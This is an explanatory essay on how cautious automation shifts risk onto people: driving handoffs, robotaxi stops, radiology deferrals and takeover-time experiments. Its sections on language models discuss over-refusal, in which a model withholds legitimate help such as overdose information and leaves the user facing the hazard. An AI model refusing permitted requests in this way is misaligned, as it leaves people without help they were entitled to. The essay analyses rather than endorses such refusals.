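# How cautious AI behavior can shift risk onto unprepared people

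## What disengagements, handoffs and refusals are

Many automated systems stop acting when they near the limit of what they can do. For example, a car may be driving itself along a highway while the person behind the wheel answers a message. The software detects roadworks it cannot handle and sounds a chime, and the driver has a few seconds to look up, see which lane is closing and steer. If the car hits the barrier anyway, the record will show that a person was driving.

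When driving software hands control to a person at roadworks, it may make a crash less likely, or it may only change who is in control when the crash happens. The same uncertainty arises when a driverless taxi stops in the middle of a street, when a chatbot declines to answer a question about medicine doses, and when a program that reads X-rays passes a hard one to a radiologist. All of these are cautious acts, and any of them may be right. But the original problem remains, and the person who now has to deal with it may have less time, information or recent practice than the software had.

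A *disengagement* is the end of automated control during operation, whether the system or a person brings it about. A *handoff* is any transfer of a task in progress from a system to a person. The two happen together on the approach to the roadworks, but a disengagement can also happen without much of a handoff. In October 2021, the driving software of a test car run by the developer Pony.ai shut down, apparently because a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

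The chime in the roadworks case is a *takeover request*. The *time budget* is the time between that request and the car reaching the hazard or the system's limit. The *takeover time* is how long the driver needs to resume control. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, the car reaches the roadworks with nobody properly driving it.

### Who watches the road and who responds

How closely the driver should have been watching depends on the kind of automation. The usual scheme, from the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, three of which matter here.

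At Level 2 (driver assistance), the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and deal with whatever the system misses. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tells car owners, "You drive, you monitor." UNECE, the United Nations commission that drafts vehicle rules used in many countries, also leaves responsibility with the driver.

At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system monitors the road. The person may look away, but must stay able to drive and must respond to a takeover request. SAE International requires a Level 3 system to be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the roadworks case, a feature that drives in traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot get past and issues a request, and the person steers around the wreck. The UNECE rules for automated lane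 keeping add two protections. The car must switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else as soon as it issues the request, and it must be able to stop if the driver does not respond.

At Level 4 (driverless operation within a limited area or set of conditions), the system watches and responds, and the occupants are passengers. SAE International permits designers to block occupants from taking over, as a way to reduce crash risk, so handing control to a person is not always the cautious choice.

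These levels describe roles. They carry no information about what anyone is actually doing. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver, as the SAE document itself points out. This matters for the person answering a message. At Level 2 that person is neglecting a duty; at Level 3 the same person is doing what the design allows, and has only to respond when the chime sounds. The barrier is just as close in both cases. The level settles who should respond, and leaves open whether they can. (For most car owners the relevant case is still Level 2, since NHTSA describes Level 3 technology as not widely available to consumers.)

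### Four cautious acts and who receives the hazard

When a system disengages with a driver on board, the driver has to deal with the hazard. A driverless car can't hand control to a driver, so its main cautious action is to stop. It should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued." The definition allows the car to stop in its current path.

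The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) that whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane is in a minimal risk condition depends on why it stopped there. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable, no driver could reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is the best available choice. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may still be the best the system can do. But the car itself could have reached the shoulder, so Smith counts the stop as a failure of the driving system. He proposed separate names for the state the system can attain and the state we should expect of it regardless of its own defects. Without the second, he argued, any system that reliably stops somewhere would qualify as Level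 4.

I find no better way to put the practical upshot than in terms of the car behind.

When a car stops in moving traffic, the driver behind it faces a stationary vehicle, whatever the reason for the stop. The hazard then passes to whoever has to get the car moving again. California uses the term *immobilization* when a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and a person must retrieve or drive it. That person may be far away. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes remote assistance, in which a helper tells the vehicle where to go but the vehicle drives itself, from remote driving, in which the helper does all the driving from another location.

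A self-driving car's cautious stop can also affect emergency crews. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that immobilized themselves to avoid a crash and then got in the way of emergency responders. Stopping reduced the car's own crash risk but may have increased the risk to society. The person in most danger could be someone who never sees the car, waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

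With language models, the cautious act is usually a *refusal*, in which the model withholds requested help for safety reasons. It may refuse outright or deflect, for instance with a general suggestion to see a professional. Either way, the user is left to deal with the hazard. If a parent asks whether the number of tablets a child has swallowed is dangerous and the model refuses to answer, the child may still be in danger and the parent still doesn't know. If the request was legitimate and the model should have answered, the refusal is an *over-refusal*.

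In a *deferral*, a model passes a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. For example, it may leave a hard X-ray to a radiologist, and the patient has to wait for the result. The case goes to someone qualified to decide it, whereas a car's takeover request goes to whoever is in the driver's seat. But an expert with a long queue may still give the case less attention than it needs.

### Counting the harm

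A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the terms for harm. Suppose cars of one model approach the same roadworks 10,000 times. The software would crash four times if it kept driving, while the drivers would crash six times if it handed control to them with little time to take over.

*System-attributed risk* is harm counted against the system because it was in control or gave the answer. Here it falls from four crashes to none. *Net risk* is the expected harm to everyone affected, including harm after the system has stopped, refused or handed over. It rises from four crashes to six. *Displaced risk* is the harm that is no longer counted against the system and now falls on someone else.

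If the request comes earlier and the drivers crash only once, that crash is still left off the system's record, but net risk falls from four crashes to one, so the handoff was a good idea. Shifting risk onto drivers is therefore not enough to make a handoff wrong. That depends on the total harm with and without the handoff, which a formal decision rule can compare exactly.

*Risk transfer* is a change that leaves some group facing more risk, even if total risk falls. If the software's four crashes would have hurt only people in the car, and the one remaining crash hits a road worker, then road workers are worse off. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, think a lower total is necessary but not enough. They cite an example in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which many people might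 reject despite the 900 lives saved. They read a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves as taking the opposing view, that any measurable fall in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner. The disagreement is partly about ethics, so better crash data would not settle it.

Counting only at-fault crashes can also hide risk. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. If the law always faults the driver behind, none of these crashes would count against the fleet. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety figures to include every crash, whoever was to blame.

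Caution can also make a company's safety record look worse. For years California required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements, so a test driver who took over early as a precaution added to the company's total. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026 because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Among other things, companies must now report immobilizations, including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. An early takeover raises the count of disengagements but can lower the count of crashes under automated control, and neither count measures net risk.

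### When caution is right

Carrying on is not a safe default either. A system at its limits may do worse than any person would, partly because it may not detect that it has reached them. Koopman and Widen give the example of a system trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing. It might fail to recognize a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or might not detect a person there at all. A distracted driver who looks up late would still recognize the worker as a person.

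A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is a strong example of when a car should stay stopped in its lane. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled the car toward the side of the road, dragging the person 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly. Clearing the lane is normally better, but in this case staying in it would have been far safer, even though it would have held up traffic.

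The risk to the passenger also depends on when the system stops. A driverless taxi that will not set out in a storm it cannot handle inconveniences its passenger by leaving them at the curb, but one that stops halfway leaves them in traffic. Koopman and Widen want systems to decline trips outside their limits and to respond acceptably when conditions push them past those limits without warning.

Language models should also refuse some requests, such as one for help poisoning a relative. Roadworks exist whether or not the software keeps driving, but answering a dangerous request can itself create the hazard, so refusing may remove the danger instead of passing it on. The decision is hard when the same words could come from a nurse or from a person planning suicide, and the model has little evidence to tell them apart.

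### What the evidence can show

Little of the available evidence measures net risk directly. Simulator experiments can show how distraction or the time available affects a driver's takeover, but the drivers are in no danger and may be better prepared than someone on an ordinary commute. Crash investigators can often reconstruct the last seconds closely enough to judge whether the person could have avoided the crash. However, they study only crashes, so they can't tell how many similar handoffs went well. Estimating that requires fleet records, which cover many miles but include only the events that companies have to report.

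Tests of language models measure how often a model refuses requests that researchers consider legitimate. These tests normally end at the refusal, so they don't show what a real user would have done next. People who were refused can describe what they did next, but those who come forward may not be typical, and it is hard to know how they would have fared with an answer.

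## Theory: when handing over raises total risk

The decision rule for a handoff compares the total harm with and without it. If *s* is the situation and *t* is the time budget, handing over beats continuing only when

H(*s*, *t*) + T(*s*) < A(*s*)

H(*s*, *t*) is the expected harm from the situation itself when the person has *t* seconds to deal with it. T(*s*) is the expected harm the handover causes to third parties, such as a driver behind who has to brake hard. A(*s*) is the expected harm to everyone if the system continues. Expected harm weights each outcome's severity by its probability, so a 1% chance of a death can outweigh a 50% chance of a dented bumper.

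A company that counts only crashes under automated control in effect sets the left side of the inequality to zero. Handing over then looks worthwhile whenever the software has any chance of crashing, even if the car is a tenth of a second from the barrier.

T(*s*) is easy to forget when the cautious act is stopping. The minimal risk condition rests on the idea that a car that moves less is less likely to cause an accident. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this idea assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car. They describe several driverless cars in Austin that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. The stopped cars also made it harder for other drivers to see the road ahead.

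### Chow's rule and its fixed price

Chow worked out an early version of this decision for machines that recognize patterns, such as printed letters, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine can either name the letter or reject it, which means leaving it for someone else to read. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs *d*. If the machine's best guess has probability *p* of being right, then answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore reject the letter when

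1 − *p* > *d*

When *d* is 0.1, the system rejects every letter it identifies with less than 90% confidence. If its probabilities are accurate, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of letters.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rates alone. If *d* rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the machine starts answering the letters it is 89% to 90% sure of, and it gets between 10% and 11% of those wrong. Adding up all such slices gives the total error rate. In symbols, if R(*x*) is the share of letters the machine rejects when a rejection costs *x*, the error rate at cost *d* is

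E(*d*) = −∫₀ᵈ *x* dR(*x*)

This is the error rate for the machine's own answers. Any mistakes by the person who reads the rejected letters have to be counted in *d*, which is the same for every letter.

A fixed *d* is reasonable for a clerk with a tray of rejected letters, because the letters can wait and the clerk reads the last one about as well as the first. It is much less reasonable for a radiologist at the end of a long shift. Suppose (with invented numbers) that misreading an X-ray counts as a loss of 1, and that passing one on adds a loss of 0.05 in time and delay. A rested radiologist misreads 5% of the hard X-rays, so the expected loss from passing one on is 0.10. A tired radiologist misreads 20%, which raises it to 0.25. If the software is 85% sure about an X-ray, its expected loss from answering is 0.15, so it should pass the X-ray on if the radiologist is rested and answer if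 the radiologist is tired. Software with *d* fixed at 0.10 passes it on in both cases.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates an expert whose accuracy falls as they handle more cases. It belongs to research on learning to defer, which trains models to choose which cases to pass to people.

Displacement arises when *d*, the fixed penalty for handing over a case, differs from the real loss from doing so. If *d* leaves out the recipient's mistakes, the software passes on cases that it would have handled better, and the extra errors are counted as the recipient's. If *d* is too high because it was set for a tired radiologist when a rested one is on duty, the software keeps cases it should have passed on.

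### The same handoff with two seconds and with ten

The next numbers are also invented. A car's software meets 1,000 hard situations, and in each it has a 4% chance of crashing if it keeps driving. A driver who gets control crashes 7% of the time with two seconds to react and 2% of the time with ten. The example is simplified so that the handover harms nobody else and all crashes are equally bad.

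| Choice | Chance of a crash | Crashes in 1,000 situations | Crashes counted against the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4% | 40 | 40 |
| Hand over with two seconds left | 7% | 70 | 0 |
| Hand over with ten seconds left | 2% | 20 | 0 |

The last column is the same for both handoffs, even though the two-second handoff causes 30 more crashes than continuing would have and the ten-second handoff prevents 20.

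If the driver's risk falls in a straight line between two seconds and ten, it reaches 4% at 6.8 seconds. That is the break-even time budget for these numbers, so the software should keep driving if the driver would have less time than that to take over. Real drivers' risk will not fall in a straight line, and the experiments that measure takeover times give a better idea of the curve.

The 4% is an average, but the inequality applies to each situation separately. Suppose the software has a 22% chance of crashing in 100 of the situations and a 2% chance in the other 900. That still comes to 40 crashes. If it hands over only the worst 100, even with just two seconds' notice, the drivers crash 7 times and the software crashes 18 times in the rest. The total of 25 is lower than if the software always continued or always handed over with two seconds' notice. So a late handoff can be the right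 choice when the software is likely enough to crash, but the software has to be able to identify those situations.

Earlier warnings can also cause needless handoffs. Ten seconds before the roadworks, the software may not yet be able to detect whether the lane is closed. To catch all 1,000 hard situations that early, it might also have to interrupt drivers in 2,000 situations that would have turned out harmless. If each needless handoff has a 1% chance of causing a crash, for example because a startled driver swerves, that adds 20 crashes and cancels the whole benefit of warning earlier.

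### Why the recipient does worse than average

The error rate of an ordinary driver or doctor is usually too low a value for H(*s*, *t*), partly because the automation handles the easy cases. Suppose a doctor misreads 2% of easy scans and 20% of hard ones. If one scan in ten is hard, the doctor's overall error rate is 3.8%. Once software reads all the easy scans, the doctor's error rate on the rest is 20%, although the doctor is as good as before. A designer who used 3.8% to decide when to hand over would underestimate the harm about fivefold.

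The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people who supervise automated factories and power plants need to be more skilled and less busy than average when they take over, because something has probably gone wrong and fixing it will require unusual actions. Automation tends to make them less skilled and busier instead.

Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm doesn't solve this, because the operator also needs to know what the process has been doing and what it is likely to do next. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to work with. The automation can also hide early signs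 of trouble by correcting for them, so that the operator sees nothing wrong until the process is already beyond control. A driver could face the same problem if lane-keeping software steers against a fault that is pulling the car to one side, without alerting the driver, and then disengages.

Bainbridge also doubted some obvious remedies. Plant managers can require operators to write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Making the automation fail more often on purpose would keep operators alert, but they would trust it less.

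### Do skills fade?

Skills may also deteriorate without practice. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has spent years watching the automation may be a beginner again. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack them.

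The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

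That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the drop in detection. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect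 if those rates were partly due to luck. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues see this as a sign that skills had declined, but it could equally mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or that everyone was more rushed.

The drop may also be closer to the attention problem than to a loss of skill in Bainbridge's sense. The doctors did nearly as many unaided colonoscopies in the second period as in the first, so they had hardly stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues think regular AI use may have made the doctors less motivated and less focused when the AI was off.

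The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no other study with direct evidence that doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a Norwegian trial that suggests otherwise. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence interval is compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish figure. The seven less experienced doctors did no worse afterwards either, although some did few examinations in the last phase.

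The two studies measured different things at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The Polish study's timing is more relevant to handoffs, because a driver who gets a takeover request has been using the automation until that moment. But the Polish result also has more competing explanations. On this evidence, a designer should allow for some loss of performance in H(*s*, *t*) without assuming a six-point drop.

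### When many requests arrive together

The last reason is that requests for help can arrive faster than people can handle them, however capable each person is. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, many driverless cars needed help at the same time. Suppose a company's remote helpers can clear 40 requests a minute, and a city-wide problem causes its cars to send 100 a minute. The queue grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. At 40 a minute, the next car to join the queue will wait 15 minutes.

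The delay outlasts the burst. If requests then fall to an ordinary 30 a minute, the helpers shorten the queue by only 10 a minute and need another hour to clear it, even with staffing that would have looked generous on a normal day.

Even without a burst of requests, a small slowdown can greatly lengthen waits when a team is working close to its limit. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) uses a standard queueing formula in which the average wait is the probability of having to wait divided by the spare capacity. With 36 requests a minute arriving at random and a capacity of 40, the spare capacity is 4. If the helpers become 5% slower, their capacity drops to 38 and the spare capacity to 2. The average wait more than doubles because the probability of having to wait also rises.

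The harm from a handoff therefore depends on how many other cars are waiting for help. A request that a helper answers in ten seconds may easily pass the test, but the same request with 600 others ahead of it leaves the car standing in the road for a quarter of an hour, which raises both H and T. So a fleet that requests help whenever a single car would benefit can make things worse for all its cars.

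### When should a person take back control?

The inequality describes a single decision, but a person supervising software that works for hours on one task has many chances to step in. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this for AI agents, such as programs that write and edit code. In their model, either a person directs the project with help from the AI and decides how much effort to spend checking the work, or the AI works alone. The supervisor controls how quickly the project is likely to switch between these two modes, and each switch incurs a penalty.

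What drives the decision is that errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then misleads it again. Yan and colleagues describe this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. For a single type of error, the rate at time *u* is

λ(*u*) = μ + Σ φ(*u* − *u*ₖ)

where μ is the background rate, the *u*ₖ are the times of past errors, and φ is the extra risk from each one, which fades with time. Say the background rate is one error an hour, and each error adds one an hour at first, halving every 30 minutes. Just after a first error, the rate is two an hour. An hour later, if nothing else has gone wrong, it is 1.25. The supervisor therefore has more reason to take over just after an error than an hour later, even if the project looks equally good at both moments.

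Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues predicted errors better when they took past errors into account, both in records of coding agents and in a separate set of benchmark runs. They call these analyses exploratory, and they tested their predictions for the coding-agent records on only 52 errors.

They then trained a program to choose when to switch in a simulated project. It did better overall than either leaving the AI alone or keeping the person in charge throughout. How much it used the person depended heavily on how strongly each error affected later ones and on the cost of the person's time. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge for 0.9% of the time if each error had half the standard effect on later ones, 46.4% at the standard level, and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. When the fixed cost of the person's time rose from 0.75 to 1.25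 times the standard level, their share fell from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher switching fee made the program more likely to stay in whichever mode it had started in.

These percentages come from a simulation, so they are not targets for a real workplace. The model also assumes that:

- the person is reliable but expensive;
- the supervisor learns of errors promptly;
- checking makes errors less likely to spread;
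- a switch takes a random amount of time, so there is no instant emergency stop.

The model's most important assumption here is that the person works just as well in the first second after a switch as an hour later. The fee for a handoff is also the same whether the person was following the work or asleep. The model can therefore show when a competent, prepared supervisor should step in, but not when a handoff makes things worse because the supervisor is unprepared. For that, the quality of the person's work would have to depend on how much warning they had, as H(*s*, *t*) does.

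Yan and colleagues discuss late detection. If the supervisor learns of errors only after a delay, more errors can build up before anyone steps in, and it may be better to keep a person involved throughout than to call one in after something goes wrong.

### Hand over early, stop or continue

Stopping is a third option, and the system should choose whichever of the three has the lowest expected harm. Bainbridge advised factories to shut down automatically when that is simple and cheap. The same goes for a driverless car that can pull into an empty parking bay. Tandon and colleagues favor stopping as soon as possible after a mechanical failure, or when bad weather degrades the car's sensors. In those cases A(*s*) is high because the system can no longer drive well. The argument for stopping weakens as T(*s*) grows, for instance on a blind bend or in front of a fire station, and it doesn't apply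 to an aircraft in flight.

If stopping is not possible, the choice depends on how fast the situation is changing. Bainbridge thought an operator could take over by hand when the process could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. An early handoff suits roadworks that are already on the map if the driver is awake and can see the signs. It is also the right choice when the person can interpret something the software can't, such as a police officer's hand signal.

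For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wrote that a "reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever the investment needed". If designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. When failures develop more slowly, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly in a realistic simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get so little practice on the job.

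A car two seconds from a barrier is on the fast side of this divide. If the software can still brake and steer, it should usually keep doing both, even though any crash will then go on its record. It can also sound the chime so that the driver starts to look up. Slowing down gives the driver more time, and so a better chance of being ready when the software hands over control. A car 100 metres from the barrier reaches it in about 3.3 seconds at 30 metres per second, but in about 6.7 seconds at half that speed.

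The same inequality applies when a language model refuses a question, with the harm to people who go without an answer on the left and the harm from answering on the right. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a dangerous dose of a medicine, and one of them wants to poison somebody. If answering the poisoner would add 50 units of harm, and a refusal would cause the other 999 people an average of 0.1 units each, then refusing everyone prevents 50 units of harm and causes about 100. If the answer would add 500 units, because it contains something the poisoner could not easily find elsewhere, the model should refuse.

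## Experiments on drivers asked to take over

The worked example calculated the break-even time budget from an invented curve for how fast a driver's risk falls as the warning gets longer. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments relevant to the real curve, nearly all in driving simulators. Most measure how long drivers take to resume control, but far fewer measure whether they then avoid the hazard, which we need to know to estimate H(*s*, *t*).

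### What happens in a trial

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a fairly typical experiment, which tested 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 at Delft University of Technology. Each driver sat in front of three large screens while the simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. During the drive, they did a memory task that involved watching a blue box move around. In the hardest version, they had to press a button whenever the box returned to where it had been two steps earlier.

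Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation starts, three beeps sound and the words "Please Take Over!" appear on the windshield. A crash is blocking the lane about 194 metres ahead, and at its present speed the car will reach it in seven seconds. The driver has to drop the memory task, take control, pull out to the left, pass the wreck, pull back in and hand control back to the automation. After a ten-minute practice drive, each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of the memory task.

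The simulator records the takeover time, which usually ends at the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers define that input as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%. They judge the quality of the takeover by measures such as how hard the driver then brakes and how sharply they steer. Another common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the car comes to hitting something, in seconds. A car 20 metres from a wreck and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

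In the Delft experiment, heavier traffic made all these measures worse. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt they had less time. The memory task reduced the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel more at risk, but they did not report needing significantly more time. Asking drivers whether the warning was long enough may therefore miss part of the danger.

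Other experiments vary a lot. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 of them in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and found that almost all began with a practice drive. The most common secondary task was playing a game. Some experimenters encouraged participants to concentrate on their secondary task, for instance by asking them to exchange as many emails as possible. All 36 reported takeover times, but only nine reported the time to collision and eight reported how often people crashed.

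Even the quality measures can conflict. The driver who brakes hardest may keep the longest time to collision with the wreck, but on a real road, a driver following close behind might then hit them. That harm belongs in T(*s*), the harm the handover causes to third parties, which time to collision with the wreck does not measure.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times, drawn from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

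The upper figure, an average of 19.8 seconds, is high because drivers in that experiment had a 60-second countdown. At the other extreme, drivers in one experiment took 0.87 seconds, but they only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. Neither figure is much help in estimating how long drivers need to take over at roadworks.

Urgency had one of the largest effects on how quickly drivers took over. They took an average of 2.25 seconds when a collision was eight seconds away or less, or when the experimenter told them to react as fast as they could. They took 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds to spare. Zhang and colleagues think this reflects motivation as much as ability. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel.

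Drivers holding a phone or tablet were also slower to take over. In experiments that directly compared drivers with and without a handheld device, those with one took 1.33 seconds longer, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 37 metres. The difference shrank to about 0.6 seconds in a statistical model that adjusted for urgency, the type of alert and other features of the experiments, but it remained one of the larger effects. The delay may be largely physical, since moving the arms from a device to the steering wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Under the UN rule that blanks the car's built-in screens, a driver could still be holding a phone.

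A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), found similar results. Tasks that required both looking and thinking lengthened takeover times, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened them more. The type of distraction therefore matters, as well as whether the driver is distracted at all. Somebody typing a message has more to stop doing before they can drive than somebody listening to a podcast.

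Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. This is surprising because older people generally react more slowly in simple tests. They may make up for it by taking over promptly even when there is no need to hurry, or by getting less absorbed in the secondary task. Results vary between experiments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones took 3.61. Another experiment, in which some of the drivers were talking on the phone, found no significant difference.

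Takeover time also depends on the level of automation. In an otherwise similar urgent situation, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above and 1.62 seconds at Level 2, where the driver is already supposed to be watching the road.

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues cites records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The reviewers calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated experiments. Because the records came from manufacturers, these were probably test drivers employed to watch the road. If so, their times don't show how quickly an owner answering a message would take over. The comparison still suggests that simulator times can't simply be applied to the road.

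### More time makes drivers slower and safer

Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 review of 25 experiments, as summarized by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a time budget of three seconds, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven.

Of these warnings, the three-second one produces the fastest takeover, but it leaves the driver less than two seconds to steer or brake before the hazard arrives. A driver given seven seconds takes over later but still has almost four seconds left.

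Three experiments tabulated in Liang and colleagues' review show the same pattern in direct comparisons. The last column of the table shows how long the average driver has between resuming control and reaching the hazard, calculated as the time budget minus the average takeover time.

| Experiment | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues (2013), 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
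| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Shahini and colleagues (2023), 64 km/h | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu and colleagues (2024), 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

In the 2013 experiment, drivers given two extra seconds of warning took over 0.79 seconds more slowly, which left them 1.21 more seconds to avoid the hazard. The 2024 experiment tested the widest range of warning times. Drivers given seven seconds instead of three took over 0.91 seconds more slowly but had more than four times as long to act. Beyond seven seconds, takeover times hardly changed, so drivers could use nearly all the extra warning to act. Wu and colleagues recommended the 15-second warning. Gold and colleagues recommended at least seven seconds, but noted that drivers given seven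 still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

Part of this pattern may be an artifact. A driver who hits the obstacle before taking over has no takeover time to record, so the average leaves that driver out. Short time budgets therefore remove the slowest drivers from the data, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the reported means too low.

Evidence on what drivers do after taking over supports longer warnings more directly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In other experiments cited in the 2026 review, longer time budgets led to steadier driving and fewer accidents. One of these, by Wan and Wu (2018), tested six time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds. Takeover times stayed between about two and three seconds for all six, and Wan and Wu settled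 on ten seconds as a safe and reasonably efficient budget.

It is less clear how much more than ten seconds would help. Liang and colleagues sketch an upside-down U, in which the outcome improves as the time budget grows and then slowly gets worse. But they fitted no numbers to the curve, and its vertical axis combines safety with comfort. After the peak, they expect safety to stay high but drivers to find the long wait inefficient. In one experiment, though, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Very early requests may also reduce safety if drivers treat them as false alarms and ignore the next one. That is plausible, but it depends on how often the warnings prove needless, which researchers can't learn from a single simulator session.

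A fixed number of seconds may not suit all speeds or drivers either, so some researchers favor time budgets that adapt to both. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds on 37 drivers, who typed text or searched for things on a tablet while the car drove through simulated towns and countryside. They recommend longer budgets for harmless events in complicated surroundings and shorter ones for hazardous events in simple surroundings.

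The second recommendation conflicts with the table above, possibly because of how the researchers defined the response. They stopped the timer when the driver pressed a red button on the steering wheel with a thumb, which a driver can do without knowing which lane is closed. They also recorded driving performance, mental workload and eye movements, so the recommendation doesn't rest on the button time alone, but that time by itself would be a poor reason to shorten a warning.

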